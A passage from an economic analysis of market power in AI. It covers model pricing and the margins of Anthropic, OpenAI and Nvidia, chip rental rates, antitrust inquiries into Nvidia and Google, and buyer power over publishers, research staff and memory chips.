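The prices of open-weight models give a rough estimate of the missing cost. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition among these hosts should push its price towards what it costs to run. If a closed model of equal ability sold for ten times as much, its Lerner index would be 0.9 if it cost the same to run, or 0.7 if it were larger and cost three times as much to run. Both figures assume that the open-weight model sells at cost, and the method works only for closed models that have an open-weight equal.

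Company accounts provide a better check. The usual measure is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of supplying what the company sold. It resembles the Lerner index but uses the average cost of supply instead of the marginal cost. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the filing that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the company made its first operating profit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue then reached $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

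Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic kept about 52 percent of its revenue after paying for all its computing in the second quarter, and 42 percent in the third. Sacra warns that these figures aren't gross margins, because the computing bill covers more than customers' requests. Excluding the computing used for research would raise the percentages. If only half of the third-quarter bill went on serving customers, for example, that quarter's figure would be 71 percent.

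Published estimates of Anthropic's margin differ widely. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook put the gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. That now looks low, unless the company has large costs of supply besides computing. The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a figure nearly twice as high. Neither figure means much unless the reader knows which costs were deducted. Still, the accounts make it hard to believe that Anthropic as a whole sells its models at or below the average cost of running them.

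However, the marginal cost may be much higher than the average. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had made a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The $5 billion of short-term compute was about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter, and Sacra says it came at a higher rate than the rest. Once a company has filled the capacity it booked in advance, it must rent more at the higher rate to serve another request, so its markup on that request is smaller than the average suggests.

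The operating loss is weak evidence about prices. Sacra notes that Anthropic's third-quarter costs included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations, more than three times the loss. A company can also charge well above its running costs and still make no profit, as in the earlier example with a training bill.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI charges a large markup. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that it remains far from profitable. 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, gives the adjusted operating loss as $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Because these figures combine the cost of answering requests with the cost of research,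 they are consistent with a large markup on each token or with none. OpenAI also bears the cost of answering requests from a great many people who pay nothing.

Investors are betting that markups will last. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If competition drove prices down to running costs, the company could not earn those margins. Rijo reports that Anthropic has also committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing.

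### What a token price tells the buyer

A price is a useful signal only if buyers know what they are paying for. AI models are priced by the token, but buyers do not choose how many tokens they use, as they would choose how many tonnes of steel to buy. They pay for input tokens, which make up the request and any attached documents, and for output tokens, which make up the response. PitchBook reports that Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and that OpenAI charges six times as much on two of its own. Output costs more because a model can process a whole request in one pass, but it generates the response one token at a time and has to go through its entire memory for each.

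With a reasoning model, the output includes the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer. The cost of one attempt at a task is

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

If the model sometimes fails and the customer can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost of a success is this amount divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a long contract and can choose between two models, with these invented figures:

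| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $5 | $2 |
| Output price per million tokens | $25 | $10 |
| Input tokens | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Reasoning tokens | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| Answer tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.20 | $0.24 |
| Attempts that succeed | 90% | 80% |
| Cost of one success | $0.22 | $0.30 |

Model B's tokens are 60 percent cheaper, but each good summary costs 35 percent more. The price list does not show this, so the law firm would have had to run both models on its own contracts and calculate the cost per good summary. In a milder, real case, Kimi K3's heavy use of tokens cancelled part of its price advantage.

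The OECD notes the same problem for the whole economy. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of using AI may rise while the OECD's index of token prices falls. That isn't necessarily bad for customers, since an agent may do a day's work where a chatbot answered a question. But a token price index doesn't show whether a customer is getting more done or the model just uses more tokens for the same work.

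The token count can also change after the customer has chosen a supplier. If an update made Model B reason for 29,000 tokens instead of 19,000, an attempt would cost $0.34 instead of $0.24, a rise of 42 percent with no change in the listed price. The law firm would see the larger bill, but if the provider hides the reasoning, the firm could not tell whether the extra reasoning was useful or even took place. This gives a dishonest provider a way to overcharge. Du expects future price schedules to combine visible tokens, hidden reasoning tokens and adjustable thinking time, which would make suppliers even harder to compare.

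Even an honest and predictable price per token averages over tasks that cost very different amounts to serve. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of two providers whose models do a medical task equally well with the same number of tokens. The first charges 6 cents per token and incurs a cost of 1 cent, while the second charges 7 cents and incurs a cost of 4 cents. (Real prices are far lower.) The customer picks the first and pays 6 cents per token. If the two competed for this task, the first would only have to match the second's cost, and the customer could pay 4 cents.

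Rontogiannis and colleagues design an auction to create this kind of competition. Providers bid for a stream of similar requests, and the platform learns from their answers which ones meet the customer's quality standard. It then sends most requests to the qualified provider with the lowest cost and pays it roughly the second-lowest cost. In tests on mathematics and general questions, the price was sometimes close to the winner's cost and sometimes far above it. When one provider was much cheaper to run than all the others, a customer could pay more than under fixed prices. The auction removes the distortion caused by charging one rate for every task, but the winner can still charge whatever markup its cost advantage allows. The auction also needs many similar requests and a reliable way to grade the answers, so it suits code that can be tested automatically better than legal advice.

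Providers have reason to charge different customers different markups. Bergemann and colleagues, cited by Rontogiannis and colleagues, work out the menu of token prices that earns a provider the most when its customers differ. A menu here is a set of versions at different prices, such as a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one. The provider can't see how much each customer would pay, so it designs the menu to make customers sort themselves by the version they choose.

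In a simple example, a casual user values a month of the basic model at 4 and the advanced model at 6, while a professional values them at 6 and 20. Serving a customer costs the provider 1 with the basic model and 2 with the advanced one. The provider profits most by charging 4 for the basic model and 18 for the advanced one. It can't charge the professional 20, because the professional would then prefer the basic model, which is worth 2 more to them than its price. The provider's profit is 19, compared with 18 if it sold only the advanced model.

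The menu benefits a customer whom a single high price would have excluded, but it also gives the provider a reason to make its cheap model worse. If the basic model were worth only 4 to the professional, perhaps because of a limit that casual users never reach, the provider could raise the price of the advanced model to 20. Du finds that one company's most expensive model can be priced at 200 times its cheapest and believes the gap far exceeds the difference in cost, though Du's data don't include running costs. In the example, the advanced model costs the provider twice as much to supply as the basic one but sells for four and a half times the price. A customer who took these prices as a guide to scarcity would use the advanced model too little.

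## Evidence on the prices of chips and cloud computing

The companies that sell AI models have powerful suppliers of their own. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, earns a much higher margin than Anthropic, and research costs explain little of the difference. Rents for computers that use Nvidia's chips rose steeply in 2026, but the increase is harder to interpret because computing was also scarce, and scarcity raises prices even when sellers compete.

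### Who dominates chips and cloud computing

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the GPU market in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Nvidia's share alone gives the GPU market a score of at least 8,100 out of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The three cloud companies' shares give the cloud market a score of at least 1,825, just above the American threshold for high concentration.

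These shares are three years old, and the GPU figure leaves out other kinds of AI chip, such as those Google and Amazon design. In more recent accounts, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so its products sold on average for about four times what they cost to supply. If the gross margin approximates the Lerner index, Nvidia is pricing like a firm that would lose only about 1.3 percent of its sales if it raised prices by one percent.

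Fixed costs explain little of this markup. Nvidia had about $86.6 billion left after paying for what it sold, and its operating expenses, which include research, were only $9.2 billion. Its past profits may be a fair reward for research it did long before anyone knew how many AI chips the world would want, but that doesn't explain why competitors haven't yet driven the margin down.

Nvidia has competitors. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, reports that Broadcom is developing specialised chips with Google, and that AMD has deals worth billions of dollars with several AI developers and cloud companies. OpenAI has also designed a chip. Landes and Posner's formula for a dominant firm shows how much such rivals could matter. If the elasticity of market demand is 1 and rivals expand output by 5 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, the dominant firm's Lerner index is 0.6 when it has 90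 percent of the market and 0.28 when it has 70 percent.

But rivals can restrain Nvidia only if they can expand and customers can switch to them. Many AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and adapting them to another company's chips takes work. Rivals also need some of the same manufacturers as Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. At the current rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. Such commitments encourage suppliers to build factories, but they may also leave less capacity for other buyers.

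The same filing shows that the biggest cloud and internet companies accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, down from about 69 percent a year earlier. Sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses nearly tripled. Google and Amazon can use their own chips if Nvidia charges too much, but a small cloud company whose customers have asked for Nvidia chips has less choice.

### Scarcity rent and monopoly markup

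Competitors also charge more than marginal cost when they have no spare capacity, because the price rises until buyers want no more than sellers can supply. The part of the price above marginal cost is then a scarcity rent. It allocates the limited supply to the buyers who value it most and gives firms a reason to build more capacity.

In the usual example, demand is P = 100 − Q and marginal cost is 20. If there are only enough chips to supply 50 units, competitors sell all 50 at a price of 50, which includes a scarcity rent of 30 per unit. A monopolist with the same chips sells 40 units at 60 and leaves capacity for ten units idle. Buyers value those ten units at 55 on average, which is 35 more than their marginal cost, so the deadweight loss is 350.

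| Capacity | Competitors sell | Monopolist sells | Monopolist leaves idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 at a price of 70 | 30 at a price of 70 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 at a price of 60 | 40 at a price of 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 at a price of 50 | 40 at a price of 60 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 at a price of 20 | 40 at a price of 60 | 40 |

When capacity is 40 or less, the monopolist charges the same price as competing firms would, so nobody could tell from the price, the markup or the number of chips in use whether the market is a monopoly or competitive.

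A monopolist then does harm by building too little capacity. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 20 to run. Competitors keep building until the price falls to 50, at a capacity of 50, where their scarcity rent just covers the cost of construction. A monopolist would build only 25 and charge 75. All its chips would be in use, so it could truthfully tell customers that it had sold out.

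Prices that stay well above the full cost of new capacity for a long period are better evidence of market power than a high price alone. How long they must stay there to suggest market power depends on how quickly competitors could build. The OECD describes the supply of AI chips as slow to respond to price, with long development times, so even a competitive industry could earn large scarcity rents for a few years.

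### Rents for AI chips in 2026

Computing rents vary greatly with contract length. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by yearly rent per megawatt of data-centre power.

| Contract | Length | Yearly rent per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million |
| Nvidia's contract with IREN | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million |
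| Nscale's average | 5 years | $13.45 million |
| Microsoft's contract with IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million |

CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. At the short-term rent, a builder would recover a typical cost of $50 million per megawatt in 15 months. Microsoft, by contrast, pays IREN roughly what the capacity costs to build.

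This pattern looks more like temporary scarcity than lasting market power. Suppose a five-year contract costs $15 million a year, and the first year alone would fetch $40 million. The other four years would then be worth an average of $8.75 million each, which is about the cost of building. Buyers and sellers seem to expect the shortage to last only a year or so. A cloud company that expected to keep its market power would demand more for the later years.

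Long contracts are also cheaper for other reasons. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and a builder with a guaranteed customer can borrow at a lower rate. The companies also signed these contracts at different times and for different equipment. The figures therefore support the scarcity explanation without proving it.

In late November 2026 the shortage appeared to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which summarises The Information's reporting. The summary attributes the fall partly to new American export controls and partly to weaker demand, as borrowing became more expensive and data centres took longer to build. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains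 that restricting Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia may leave more chips for American customers.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent, and that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 older H200 chips (自由時報, *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*, 2026). At the market rent of late November, that many H200s would cost about $3 billion a year.

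In the example, raising capacity from 40 to 50 lowers the competitive price from 60 to 50 but leaves the monopolist's price at 60. SpaceX's price cut is therefore consistent with a competitive rental market. But weaker demand would also lead a monopolist to cut its price. If the most any buyer would pay fell from 100 to 80, the monopolist's price would fall from 60 to 50.

Subletting is stronger evidence of competition, because a cloud company can't keep rental prices high by holding back chips if its customers are free to sublet the chips they rent. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups have more computing capacity than they can use.

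Not every rent fell. Musk confirmed SpaceX's cut but said rents for large clusters, used to train big models, were still rising. Hourly rents for Blackwell B200 chips fell by 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November, according to figures from the rental marketplace Ornn cited by 财联社. Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 rent at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, up from the week before, and reports that H200 rents rose by 14.7 percent. Price indexes may disagree because they use different data, but some of the variation is probably real.

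A developer training a frontier model needs many thousands of chips that work together, so it can't rent a few from each of many sellers. Market power is more likely to persist in large clusters because few companies can offer them. If Musk is right, the cheaper small clusters help start-ups but do little for the companies competing to build the best models.

The published rents are also weak evidence of what the three largest clouds charge. *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?* (Kutler, 2026) quotes Don Wilson, an investor in the index company Silicon Data, who says its indexes draw on many smaller AI clouds and don't rely on a few large providers' prices. A business that already keeps its data with Amazon or Microsoft may not be able to benefit from a cheaper chip elsewhere, especially if it has to pay to move the data.

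The large cloud companies are expanding rapidly, but this doesn't show that they are building as much as competing companies would. The OECD cites figures showing that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Some of that money goes on things other than cloud capacity, and a monopolist would also expand if demand grew. In the example, if the keenest buyer would pay 200 instead of 100 and capacity were plentiful, a monopolist would raise its output from 40 to 90, while competing companies would raise theirs from 80 to 180.

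### Whether Nvidia's margin is a scarcity rent

A cloud company that rents out computing at cost still passes on Nvidia's markup, so competition between cloud companies can't remove that part of the price. If half of the $50 million cost of building a megawatt of computing capacity went on Nvidia's products, about $18.7 million of it would be Nvidia's gross profit.

Nvidia's large profit suggests that it has something rivals can't match, such as better chips or the software that customers already use. Nvidia might instead attribute its margin to a shortage of factory capacity, but the extra profit from a shortage normally goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, and TSMC owns the factories. If chip designers were close competitors, they would bid against each other for TSMC's capacity until TSMC collected most of that profit. TSMC may, however, charge less than it could to keep Nvidia as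 a long-term customer, in which case part of Nvidia's margin is profit from the shortage that TSMC has given up.

Nvidia's margin has also been steady, even as revenue doubled. It was 73.4 percent a year earlier and 75 percent in the previous quarter. Scarcity rents usually move with the balance of supply and demand, whereas a monopolist's percentage markup stays the same if the elasticity of demand does. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Higher costs, lower prices or a different mix of products could explain the expected fall.

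Falling rents will provide a better test. A cloud company will pay no more for a chip than it expects to earn from renting it out. If rents stay low, Nvidia will have to accept lower prices or sell fewer chips. At today's costs, it could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of about 50 percent. Keeping prices up while factories stood idle would be strong evidence of market power. The bank Mizuho estimated, according to Cailian Press, that price cuts of 4 to 13 percent would reduce Nvidia's earnings per share by 6 to 18 percent in its 2029 financial year.

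Nvidia also competes with the chips it has already sold. In late November, its older H100 chip rented for $2.95 an hour, less than a third of the rent for a B200. Kutler reports that in July the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used Nvidia chips. Although Nvidia can restrict production of new chips, it can't withdraw the ones it has sold, so they limit what it can charge for work that doesn't need the latest model.

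### Investments that hide the price

Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use its chips, and it rents computing from IREN. People call such deals circular because money a supplier pays to a customer can come back as sales. These deals can make it impossible for an outsider to know what the customer really paid.

Suppose a company buys chips at a list price of $100 million, and the chip maker pays $30 million for shares in that company. If the shares are worth $30 million, the chips cost $100 million. If the shares are worth only $10 million, the chip maker has in effect given a $20 million discount, and the chips cost $80 million. The effective price therefore depends on the value of a young company that may never make a profit.

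Circular deals also make it harder to judge demand. Investors treat rising chip sales as a sign that people want AI, but in this example the seller provided $30 million of the $100 million. The investment can still be sensible if the customer is promising and can't borrow elsewhere. It becomes a problem if the customer's own sales never cover the cost of the chips, because factories and data centres will have expanded to meet demand that the supplier paid for.

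Cloud companies can create the same confusion by accepting shares as payment or by investing in the form of credits, which the developer can spend only on that company's computing. If a cloud company provides credits with a list price of $100 million in return for shares worth $60 million, the developer has paid 60 percent of the list price. Anyone who values the developer's computing at $100 million will overestimate what its models cost to run and underestimate its markup.

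A stake in a customer can also lower prices. In the earlier example of two monopolists, if the computing supplier also received a fifth of its customer's profit, its most profitable price would be about 56 instead of 60, and the public would pay about 78 instead of 80. But this is a small improvement, and a supplier with several competing customers may favor the one it partly owns.

The easiest way to help a favoured customer during a shortage is to sell it more chips. Suppose a seller has 40 chips and charges 50 for each, although it could sell them all at 60. Buyers want 50 chips at the lower price, so the seller decides who gets them. It can then require buyers to take a piece of networking equipment with each chip, for 10 more than the equipment is worth. The buyer effectively pays 60 for the chip, but the chip looks cheaper than it is and the equipment looks more expensive. A competitor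 with better networking equipment may lose the sale because it has no chips to offer.

American officials are investigating whether Nvidia has done something like this. 鲍 reports that they have asked whether it offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. The inquiry is not evidence that Nvidia did this, but if it did, its chip prices have understated what customers pay for access to its chips.

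### Hugging Face and the inquiries into Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping staff (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers use it. Its annual revenue is about $150 million (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), so Nvidia would pay roughly 86 times that. The price makes more sense if Nvidia expects the platform to grow quickly or to help it sell chips.

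According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Department of Justice is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI," and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, make models on the platform easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's. Even a small drop in customers' willingness to switch could raise prices substantially. If a one percent price rise lost Nvidia 1.25 percent of its sales, instead of about 1.34 percent, its most profitable price would rise from about four times its marginal cost to five times.

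Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and clouds, and will remain an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to want cheap models, because people who use more AI need more chips. In the earlier example, a monopoly supplier of computing earns 800 when it sells to another monopolist but 1,600 when it sells to many competing model companies. Owning Hugging Face could therefore lead Nvidia to support competition between models while weakening competition between chips. Ten civil society organisations similarly warned European competition authorities that Europe could exchange dependence on model companies for dependence on a chip company.

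Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. By 29 October, the Justice Department had not announced a challenge or a "second request," the demand for further information that begins an in-depth merger review. Reuters first reported the inquiry, and CNBC confirmed it separately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

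The European Commission may have difficulty reviewing the purchase. Bologa explains that EU merger rules normally apply only when at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face is far too small. Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, was also too small, but the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of it. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to do so in court, and a ruling is due in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will probably find it harder to examine purchases of small companies whose importance doesn't show up in their revenue.

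The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct since Joe Biden was president. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its investments in other firms and whether it pressured customers. Officials have looked at Run:ai and at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. They are also examining a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives. They want to know whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid the review an ordinary purchase would have received. France has its own antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

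## Buyer power over data, staff and hardware

AI companies are large buyers as well as sellers, so they may have monopsony power, like the single employer in the earlier example. In judging whether they do, it matters more whether suppliers can refuse and sell to someone else than whether the price is low. A low price may just mean that the thing is cheap to supply, and a buyer with monopsony power may still pay a high price.

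### Publishers and Google search

Google puts AI-written answers in its search results. AI Overviews shows a summary above the links, and AI Mode replies in a conversation. Both use web pages that Google's crawler copies for ordinary search. Publishers have long accepted this copying because search sends them readers, but someone who finds the answer in the summary may never visit the site.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined this exchange in a January consultation, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), and concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their sites. Google supplied 37 percent of online referrals to 13 news and press publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. Google disputes the CMA's method. Impress and the Independent Media Association, two British press organisations, say some smaller publishers depend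 on search for up to 90 percent of their traffic.

Under the settings Google offered at the time, a publisher that wanted to stay in search but keep its text out of the AI answers also had to give up the preview text under its ordinary links. Google's research, from before it added AI to search, found that showing less detail cut traffic to publishers by 45 percent. If a publisher earns 28 percent of its revenue from search visitors and AI answers take away a quarter of those visits, it loses 7 percent of its revenue. If it gave up the previews, it would lose about 13 percent. The AI answer would probably still appear, written from other publishers' pages, so the publisher does better to let Google use its work without payment.

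The best evidence of market power comes from comparing how publishers treat different AI companies. Google has a separate setting that lets publishers withhold their pages from its Gemini assistant. The CMA cites data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, showing that publishers block this use much less often than they block rival AI assistants. Google says the setting doesn't affect search rankings, but one publisher told the CMA that the risk of unintended consequences was too great. Some publishers may block Gemini less because they value appearing in it more, but a rival without a search engine can't benefit from publishers' fear of harming their search rankings.

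### What a price of zero tells writers

Once an article exists, letting an AI system read it costs the publisher almost nothing, so the efficient price for that use is zero. But a price of zero does not help fund the next article, just as a per-token price equal to marginal cost does not help fund the training of the next model.

Suppose an investigation costs 500 to report, is worth 900 to the public and would earn the publisher 600. If AI answers take away a third of that income, the publisher would earn only 400, so it drops the story. Society loses 400, the story's value minus its cost. A licence fee of just over 100 would have made the story profitable to report.

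Prices would also help publishers decide what to write. Google doesn't tell them how often their work appears in AI Overviews, and its terms forbid them to scrape the results to find out, so a newspaper editor can't tell whether AI Overviews draw more on the paper's court reports or its recipes.

The effect of AI summaries on readership is easier to measure than their effect on journalism. PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices* cites research that found click-through rates to sites fell by 34.5 to 54.6 percent when a summary appeared. The overall fall is smaller because summaries appear on only a minority of searches. For the effect on journalism, the CMA relies on older evidence that British newspapers employed fewer frontline reporters as their revenue fell. It calculates that protecting 0.2 percent of British publishers' digital revenue would be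 worth £6 million to £17 million a year to them, but the 0.2 percent is illustrative, not measured.

Some content owners do get paid. Google has licensed posts from the discussion site Reddit since 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year. OpenAI agreed that year to pay the newspaper owner News Corp a reported $250 million over five years. Even Google, then, can't get everything free. But we can't infer from these deals what a local newspaper's archive would fetch, because AI developers have most reason to pay for material that is hard to replace or whose owner might sue.

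The law may also explain the price of zero. A buyer that can lawfully take something without paying doesn't need market power to get it free, and developers without a search engine also trained their models on web pages they hadn't paid for. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but it did so to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated copies, not because buyers were competing. Isolating Google's power would require comparing what it pays for a given use of an article with what a developer without a search engine pays for the same use, and companies rarely publish such terms.

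### The inquiries into Google

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google in December 2025. Its announcement, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, raises two concerns. Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers and creators, which would be an abuse of buyer power. It may also be giving itself privileged access to their work, which would put rival developers at a disadvantage. The inquiry covers videos on YouTube, which Google owns. Sinico (2025), in *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*, reports the Commission's concern that Google doesn't pay YouTube creators when it uses their videos for AI, and bars rivals from using the same videos. If so, Google's buyer power also reduces what it spends to supply AI.

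Britain went further in June 2026, when the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers and from training its models, without any penalty in ordinary search. Google has nine months to comply with the final decision, also called *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA set no price. It had said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on payment, but now says it may act sooner. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, calls the present arrangement "compelled consent" and argues that control without payment leaves the imbalance in place.

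Google announced a worldwide opt-out on the day of the British decision. The Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). A publisher that opts out disappears from the part of the page that readers increasingly see first. The CMA also expects Google to find substitutes for much of the text that publishers withhold. A single publisher therefore has little bargaining power, although a large group that withheld its work together would have more.

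Turkey's competition authority has come closest to regulating the price of publishers' content. Its interim order of October 2026 says that Google's terms must reflect the economic value of news publishers' content, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The announcement gives no deadline or technical method. In France, where Google launched its AI answers in July, five publishing groups complained to the Commission in October. They have published no traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), so outsiders can't yet judge how much the new features have hurt them.

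### Research staff

Many companies seem to be competing to hire the best-known AI researchers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that faced no competition for these people would have no reason to offer so much.

High pay can still be lower than it would be with more competition among employers, as it was for the baseball players whose contracts tied them to one team. Suppose three companies want the same researcher, who is worth $10 million a year to the first, $8 million to the second and $5 million to the third. The first company has to pay just over $8 million. If it absorbs the second company, it has to pay just over $5 million. An outsider might still take the high salary as a sign of healthy competition.

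In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The start-up may continue to exist, but it no longer competes seriously for researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that August, for a reported $2.7 billion.

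These deals can also increase competition for staff, because a researcher may join a start-up, and an investor may fund it, partly in the hope of such a deal. But they obscure prices, because one payment covers both the technology and the people, and outsiders cannot tell how much was for each.

Regulators have mostly examined how such deals affect products. The CMA decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor in chatbots and models. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, notes that regulators allowed many earlier technology purchases because they involved young competitors or were "acquihires," made mainly to obtain staff.

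Contracts can weaken competition for staff too. A non-compete clause bars people who leave a company from working for a rival for some time. California's courts don't enforce these clauses, which helps researchers in Silicon Valley, but Google DeepMind in London has reportedly used clauses lasting up to a year. It pays people while they wait, but a year away from frontier research sets them back when models become outdated within months. The research they would have done elsewhere is also lost.

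In the clearest case of technology companies holding down pay, the US Justice Department in 2010 accused Apple, Google, Intel and others of agreeing not to approach one another's staff. The companies settled, and four of them later agreed to pay $415 million to employees who had sued. These employers needed an agreement because they were competing for the same people. There is no public evidence of a similar agreement between AI developers today. If one existed, artificially low pay would lead students to think AI research skills were less scarce than they are, and fewer would learn them.

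### Overbuying

In the chip market, the seller holds most of the power. Nvidia's markup is so large that hard bargaining by buyers such as Google and Amazon pushes the price towards the competitive level, not below it.

A buyer can also harm competition by paying too much. In overbuying, a firm bids up the price of an input, or reserves more than it needs, to deprive its rivals of supply. Suppose two developers each need 40 units of memory, and the price per unit equals the total number of units sold. Each buys 40 units at a price of 80 and pays 3,200. If the first developer buys 20 extra units, the price rises to 100. The second developer's bill rises by 800 to 4,000, but the first developer's bill rises by 2,800 to 6,000. Overbuying therefore makes sense only if it drives the rival out, or weakens it enough for the first developer to recover the money later.

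The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons (2007). Weyerhaeuser bought about 65 percent of the alder logs for sale in its part of the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a smaller sawmill that closed in 2001, accused Weyerhaeuser of bidding up log prices to ruin it. The trial judge had let the jury find against Weyerhaeuser if the company bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep them from Ross-Simmons.

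The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard as too loose. It required proof that the high bids had raised the buyer's costs above the revenue from what it sold, and that the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later by using monopsony power. Companies also bid high for innocent reasons, such as planning to expand or fearing a shortage, and the Court didn't want to deter such bids. It noted that a buyer could sometimes also recover its losses by charging its own customers more, if the firms it drove out had competed with it to sell the final product. That possibility matters in AI because developers compete for both hardware and customers.

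### OpenAI and the memory shortage

In October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, which together with Micron of the US make most of the world's memory chips. Sina's *美国AI研发机构OpenAI每月需90万片存储晶圆，为何能撬动全球芯片产业格局？* (2026) puts OpenAI's needs at 900,000 wafers (silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month, or 57 percent of world capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Other estimates at the time were nearer 40 percent. Either share would be very large for one company, but the agreements were letters of intent to work towards that volume, not firm orders.

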